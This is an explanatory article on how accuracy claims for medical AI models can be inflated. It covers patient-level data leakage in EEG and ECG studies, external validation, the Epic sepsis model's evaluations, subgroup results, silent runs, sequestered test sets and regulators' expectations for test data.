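
Aggul (2026), in *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning*, measured the effect of letting windows from the same person appear in both the training and test sets. The data were public EEGs from 121 children, half of them with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and 149 adults, two-thirds of them with Parkinson's disease. Aggul cut the EEGs into two-second windows, each overlapping the next by one second, and randomly put 80% of the windows in the training set. With that split, about 96% of test windows overlap at least one training window. The model seemed to detect ADHD with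 a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 95.6%. When Aggul kept all of a child's windows in the same set, balanced accuracy fell to 61.0%, where guessing would give 50%. For Parkinson's disease, it fell from 92.0% to 56.2%.

The size of the error depends on the model. Geethapriya and Pattabiraman (2026) used the same 121 children in *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG*. A support vector machine, an older type of model that worked from the strength of different brain rhythms, lost 24.4 points of accuracy on unseen children. A convolutional network that worked from the raw signal lost only 2.5. They conclude that such networks generalise better across people, but a random split can still greatly overstate a convolutional network's accuracy on new people. In *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* (Brookshire, Kasper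 and colleagues, 2024), a convolutional network trained to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from people who had memory complaints but no measurable impairment was 99.8% accurate with a random split and 53.0% accurate on new people.

Brookshire and colleagues found a smaller gap for seizure detection. Each patient in that test had segments both with and without seizures, so recognising the patient was not enough to get the label right.

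Heartbeat classification has the same problem. *DeepArrhythmia* (2026) compared the two kinds of split for a published network on the MIT-BIH database. The network found 90.0% of the early beats that start above the heart's lower chambers with a random split, but 9.7% when the training and test sets contained different patients.

| Task | Model | Measure | Random split | Split by patient | Source |
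|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD | Random forest | Balanced accuracy | 95.6% | 61.0% | Aggul |
| Parkinson's disease | Random forest | Balanced accuracy | 92.0% | 56.2% | Aggul |
| ADHD | Support vector machine | Accuracy | 90.0% | 65.6% | Geethapriya and Pattabiraman |
| ADHD | Convolutional network | Accuracy | 75.2% | 72.7% | Geethapriya and Pattabiraman |
| Alzheimer's disease | Convolutional network | Accuracy | 99.8% | 53.0% | Brookshire and colleagues |
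| Seizure segments | Convolutional network | Accuracy | 79.1% | 65.1% | Brookshire and colleagues |
| Early heartbeats | Convolutional network | Recall | 90.0% | 9.7% | *DeepArrhythmia* |

Of 63 EEG studies that Brookshire and colleagues reviewed, only 17 clearly avoided using recordings from the same patient in both training and testing. In ECG papers, a split that keeps patients separate is called "inter-patient". *A Systematic Review of ECG Arrhythmia Classification* (2025) credits De Chazal and colleagues with proposing this split for the MIT-BIH database.

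Even when training and test patients are separate, information leaks if developers use the test patients to choose the best version of the model. *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning* (2025) compared five ways of splitting data, using more than 100,000 trained models. Only a nested split prevented leakage, in which developers set some people aside for testing, divide the rest again to choose between versions, and only then run the chosen version on the test group. They can repeat this with different test groups until everyone has been in one.

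Some public datasets make a proper split difficult or impossible. The large Chinese collection in *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026) has no patient identifiers, so the researchers treated every recording as a different person. They checked that no two recordings of the rare condition were nearly identical, but this check could miss two ECGs taken from one patient years apart. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of popular test datasets, found that all 200 heartbeats in ECG200 came from a single recording of one patient. The beats in ECG5000 also came from one person, so a model trained on part of either dataset can't be tested on new patients using the rest.

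### Test labels from the same software

If the same ECG software labelled both the training and the test recordings, the test measures how closely the model copies the software, including its mistakes, even when the two sets come from different patients.

Measuring a network's agreement with the software can still be useful. A hospital might want a free replacement for a licensed program, or want to check that a network has learned something before paying cardiologists to test it. But the developers should not report this agreement as diagnostic accuracy.

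*ECG-FM*, which introduced the foundation model of that name, compares the model's results on a hospital's own labels with its results on the ECG machines' readings in MIMIC-IV-ECG. Several scores were similar once the researchers allowed for differences in how common each diagnosis was. The remaining gaps were mostly in diagnoses that probably need a cardiologist's judgment. The researchers consider the machine readings a practical benchmark because the model recognises their patterns consistently. But consistent patterns can still be wrong, which may help explain why the version of ECG-FM trained on those readings did badly against experts' labels in Amsterdam.

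For some conditions, a hospital has no reliable labels. *Heart failure detection in electrocardiograms using artificial intelligence and pragmatic labelling* describes a model that flagged patients with no diagnosis of heart failure, normal blood tests and a normal measurement of the heart's pumping. These could be false alarms or cases that doctors had missed. Experts would have to read the patients' notes and heart scans to find out. A test on even a few hundred patients reviewed this way would be more informative than one on thousands with uncertain labels.

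### Another hospital

A model's good score on a hospital's own patients gives little idea of how it will do elsewhere. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit* reviewed 75 studies of sepsis models and found external validation in only 27. Three studies had tested a model on patients as they arrived or on data collected for that purpose.

Before an external test, developers should finalize the model, its threshold and the way it prepares the signal. If they adjust any of these to suit the new hospital, they need to test the adjusted model on patients from that hospital whose recordings they did not use to make the adjustments. The result then applies to the adjusted version, and a third hospital would have to make its own adjustments.

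*DeepArrhythmia* reports accuracy that varied widely between databases. Its measure is micro-F1, which is close to the share of heartbeats the system classified correctly. The system scored 0.95 on new patients from the MIT-BIH database it was trained on, 0.93 on a second MIT-BIH collection, and 0.55 on a collection from St Petersburg and one from surgical patients in Korea. The researchers attribute the lower scores to differences in equipment, leads, sampling rates and the mix of heartbeats.

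They also tested a simpler model, which scored 0.6735 on the Korean collection whichever of the other three collections it had trained on. The identical scores are suspicious. The model seemed to transfer better only because it labelled nearly every beat normal, and about two-thirds of the Korean beats are normal. External accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without the sensitivity for each condition.

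Another model, described by Schots and colleagues, detects hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (a thickened heart muscle) from ECGs. It did about as well on an international group of patients as in earlier tests, even though nobody had removed the poor-quality ECGs. The researchers compared patients who had the disease with others who didn't, so the test can't show how many alarms would be false in an ordinary clinic.

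Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues' models also did well at outside hospitals, where their average AUROC was 0.983. Since AUROC can't exceed 1, that is at most 0.017 below the average at the original hospital. However, the 0.983 figure measures agreement with a language model's labels.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. In 2018 Epic, which makes hospital record software, released a model that calculates a patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes from details such as test results and medication. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

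*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published by University of Michigan researchers in 2021, reported an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays. At the threshold they tested, the sepsis model raised alarms in 6,971 stays but missed 67% of the stays with sepsis (1,709 of 2,552). Only about 12% of the alarms were correct.

Much of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic counted patients as having sepsis if hospitals billed for it, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input. It could therefore score well by flagging patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis, which would not help those doctors. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers,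 said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition that mattered less to patients and hospitals.

Later tests had mostly similar results to Michigan's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies and found an average AUROC of 0.65, with very large differences between hospitals.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, a large set of decision trees, which each hospital can retrain on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems:

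| Test | Who counted as having sepsis | Timing | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic, version 1 | Patients billed for sepsis | Sepsis began when a clinician intervened | 0.76–0.83 |
| Michigan, version 1 | Patients who met public health criteria, or who had a diagnosis code plus signs of inflammation and organ damage | Excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened | 0.63 |
| Four health systems, version 2 | Patients with a suspected infection and worsening organ function (the Sepsis-3 definition) | Excluded scores from after the patient met the definition | 0.82–0.92 |

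Epic reported 0.83 to 0.86 for the second version, and this time the outside test broadly confirmed it. The first version scored 0.65 to 0.84 in the same four systems, which makes the improvement fairly convincing. But all four systems had retrained the new version, so the study can't show how well it works without retraining.

The model's other results are less encouraging than its AUROC. To find 60% of sepsis cases, one health system needed a threshold of 14 out of 100 and another needed 37, so a hospital can't simply copy another's threshold. At these thresholds, only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. The second version gives no usable score in a patient's first hour until a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. If those count as missed, the model's sensitivity there falls from 60% to 42%, although a warning would have come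 less than an hour before these patients met the definition of sepsis.

In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the second version, and more than 100 still had the first.

### Age, sex, device and region

A model can score well overall and still work badly for one group of patients. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model in a Massachusetts hospital group. By the Sepsis-3 definition, its AUROC was 0.89 overall, 0.90 for women and 0.88 for men, but only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. In two-thirds of all visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and the model could easily rank most of these patients as low risk. A hospital that wants warnings about the patients it admits should give more weight to the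 0.75 than to the overall 0.89.

Results for small groups can be meaningless. For women admitted from obstetrics, the AUROC was 0.04 by one definition of sepsis and 0.80 by another, and each figure depended on a single case. A useful report gives the number of positive cases in each group alongside the accuracy.

Equal scores across patient groups don't prove that a model is fair if its labels omit cases that doctors missed. The Sepsis-3 definition, as Wong and colleagues applied it, counts only patients who received antibiotics and had a sample tested for infection, so it leaves out any patients whose sepsis doctors didn't recognize.

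To compare devices, developers can group the results by manufacturer and model, which hospitals can usually leave in a de-identified file. But an intensive care unit and a clinic may have very different patients as well as different machines, so it's better to compare machines within the same ward or, if possible, record the same patients on both machines.

*Reliable but Wrong?* (Arledge, Hollen and colleagues, 2026) tested ICLabel, a widely used program that helps researchers clean EEGs, on children's recordings, where age caused a complete failure. Other software first separates an EEG into components from different sources, such as the brain, eyes and heart. ICLabel then estimates how likely each component is to come from each source. Its developers had trained it mainly on adults and used its recognition of adult heartbeats to show how well it worked.

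The researchers examined EEGs from 47 children in a trial of family therapy and found 92 heartbeat components by eye. ICLabel labelled none of them as heart activity. It gave 66 of them a 0% chance of coming from the heart and classified 13 as mainly brain activity. A program that removed only the components labelled "heart" would have kept all 92.

These errors could have changed the trial's conclusions. Among children with at least one heartbeat component, the therapy appeared to affect one type of brain rhythm when the heartbeats stayed in the data, but the effect disappeared when the researchers removed them. Testing ICLabel on adults could not have revealed the problem. However, the study covers one small trial, and the team began it because they had already noticed such failures, so ICLabel may do better with other children.

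Region is the hardest of these to test with public data. None of the 16 important ECG databases that Clifford lists is from Africa. Developers therefore can't use public recordings to find out whether a model works for African patients, and African hospitals can't easily check a company's claims before they buy. The mix of diseases also varies by region. Schots and colleagues note that Nigeria has the world's highest rate of a type of heart failure that occurs around childbirth, and this condition may be rare in a model's training data.

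About 1,200 women took part in a Nigerian trial of AI screening for this condition, which shows that such research is possible in Africa. Until recordings from African patients are publicly available, a developer who wants to sell a model in Africa needs to work with a hospital there, and anyone else should treat the model's accuracy there as unknown.

### A silent run on live data

Stored recordings are tidier than live ones. On a ward, a test result may arrive late, an electrode may fall off, or a software update may change a file format. In a silent run, the model analyses live data but doctors don't see its answers, so the hospital can find these problems without putting patients at risk.

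Dutta and colleagues did this with Epic's second version from March to August 2024, before deciding whether to use it. They had trained it on patients from early 2023. During the run it calculated scores every 15 minutes, and they kept the model and its settings unchanged. They then compared the same scores with three definitions of sepsis:

| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
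| SEP-1 | Judging the quality of hospitals | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health statistics | 2.0% | 0.85 |

A company could truthfully quote any of the three figures. At a threshold where the model detected 82% of Sepsis-3 cases, about one in nine flagged visits involved sepsis.

Hiding a model's alarms from doctors during testing also keeps the alarms from affecting the labels. Doctors who see an alarm may order antibiotics and tests that they would otherwise have skipped, and those orders can make the patient meet the definition of sepsis. The alarm is then counted as correct partly because doctors responded to it. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk, because the alerts in their four health systems were live. They think the effect was small, since sepsis did not become more common after the change and doctors had already been receiving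 alerts from the first version.

The two studies differ on how much the model's second version depends on doctors already suspecting sepsis. Wong and colleagues found only slightly lower accuracy when they required the warning to come before doctors ordered antibiotics or tests for sepsis. Dutta and colleagues found that AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test that often signals concern about sepsis. The studies handled timing differently, which may explain some of the disagreement. A hospital that wants early warnings should measure the model's accuracy on its own data, using only scores from before doctors act on a suspicion of sepsis.

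A model's measured accuracy also depends on whether researchers score each patient or each prediction. A patient-level test typically uses the highest score from the whole stay, so a single high score can count as a success even if it came days before the patient fell ill. A prediction-level test checks whether sepsis followed each score within a set time. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the same model had an AUROC of 0.86 by the first method and 0.62 by the second. The second figure is closer to what doctors who respond to individual alerts will experience. Wong and colleagues calculate that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours.

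A silent run needs to be longer when the condition is rarer. A hospital that records 20 EEGs a day would need almost a year and a half to reach the 10,500 recordings in the status epilepticus example. A shorter run can still reveal technical faults and show how many false alarms the model raises.

### Sequestered test sets

Even a well-made test set becomes less reliable with reuse. Each time developers look at the results and change the model, they fit it a little more closely to those patients. Suppose 10 teams enter models that are each correct 80% of the time, and a contest scores them on 400 recordings. By luck alone, the best will score about 83%. With 10,000 entries, the best will score about 88%, although none of the models is better. This assumes that the models make independent errors. Real entries resemble one another, so the effect will be smaller.

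A sequestered test set avoids this because model builders never see it. In the PhysioNet Challenges, teams send in their code and the organisers run it. Clifford explains that each team gets up to five trial entries and ten official ones, which the organisers score on separate validation data. The team then chooses one entry to run once on the hidden test set. Kaggle contests allow at least two attempts a day on the validation data and sometimes as many as 100.

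The organisers keep the test data secret after the contest so that nobody can tune a model to that data and then claim to have beaten the winner. A team that later improves its method can ask for another run if it sends a draft of its paper and explains what it changed. Teams must also supply code that can retrain the model from scratch, which makes it easier for others to check the work.

Hiding the test recordings from a model's developers doesn't correct wrong labels or make the patients more varied. If the recordings come from the same hospital as the training data, the test is still only internal. Hiding them works best when combined with external validation. In that arrangement, a second hospital keeps its recordings, runs the developer's model itself and returns only the scores.

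### What regulators ask about test data

Regulators in the US and Europe generally treat diagnostic software as a medical device. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI, which recommends that companies keep test data independent of training data, test on patients who represent the people the device is for, explain how they made the reference standard, and report results for subgroups such as age and sex. The guidance is not binding, but the FDA is likely to question a company that ignores it.

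In Europe, a device needs a CE mark, which indicates that it meets the Medical Device Regulation. The EU's AI Act adds rules for high-risk systems, which include much medical AI. Under Article 10, training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also reflect the place and setting in which people will use the system. The article sets no minimum number of patients or hospitals, so a company has to justify its own choice.

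These duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a July 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The later date applies to AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices.

Schots and colleagues describe a new technical standard for ECG equipment, 80601-2-86, which includes test methods and datasets for software that interprets ECGs. The tests depend on what the software is for, not on the type of machine it runs on.

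An AI device can have official clearance without good public evidence behind it. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) examined the FDA's public summaries for 130 AI devices. Companies had tested 126 of the devices only on previously collected data. Fifty-nine of the summaries gave no sample size, and only 17 mentioned performance in demographic subgroups. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) found similar gaps in the summaries for 692 devices. Only 3.6% reported patients' race or ethnicity, and more than four-fifths left out their ages. Companies may have given the FDA more evidence than the summaries contain, but a hospital deciding whether to buy a device can't rely on evidence it hasn't seen.

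### Questions for a published accuracy figure

Dave and colleagues cite a model that locates heart attacks from a single ECG lead with 99.7% accuracy. They point out that its recordings came from a carefully selected collection with little noise. That collection has only 549 recordings, and the model sorts them into 11 categories, so some categories probably contain few patients. A reader could put these questions to the study, or to any other accuracy claim:

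| Question | Reassuring answer | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| How many people had the condition? | A count of patients, with a confidence interval | Only a count of beats or segments |
| Could one person be in both training and test sets? | The developers split the data by patient | A random split, or no explanation |
| Who made the test labels? | Several experts who didn't see the model's answers | The software that labelled the training data |
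| Could the model see signs that doctors already suspected the condition? | Only earlier data counted | Treatment or test orders among the inputs |
| Which recordings did the researchers leave out? | Few, with reasons and numbers | Only clean or clear-cut recordings remained |
| When did they choose the threshold? | Before the test | After seeing the test results |
| How many versions did they try on the test data? | One | Many, or an unstated number |
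| Where else did they test it? | At unrelated hospitals, without changes | At the original hospital only |
| Does the positive predictive value apply here? | The condition is about as common as in the study | An enriched test set with no correction |
| Does it work for patients like ours? | Results by age, sex, device and region, with case counts | A single average |
| Has anyone run it on live data? | Yes, with the results hidden from doctors | Only on stored recordings |
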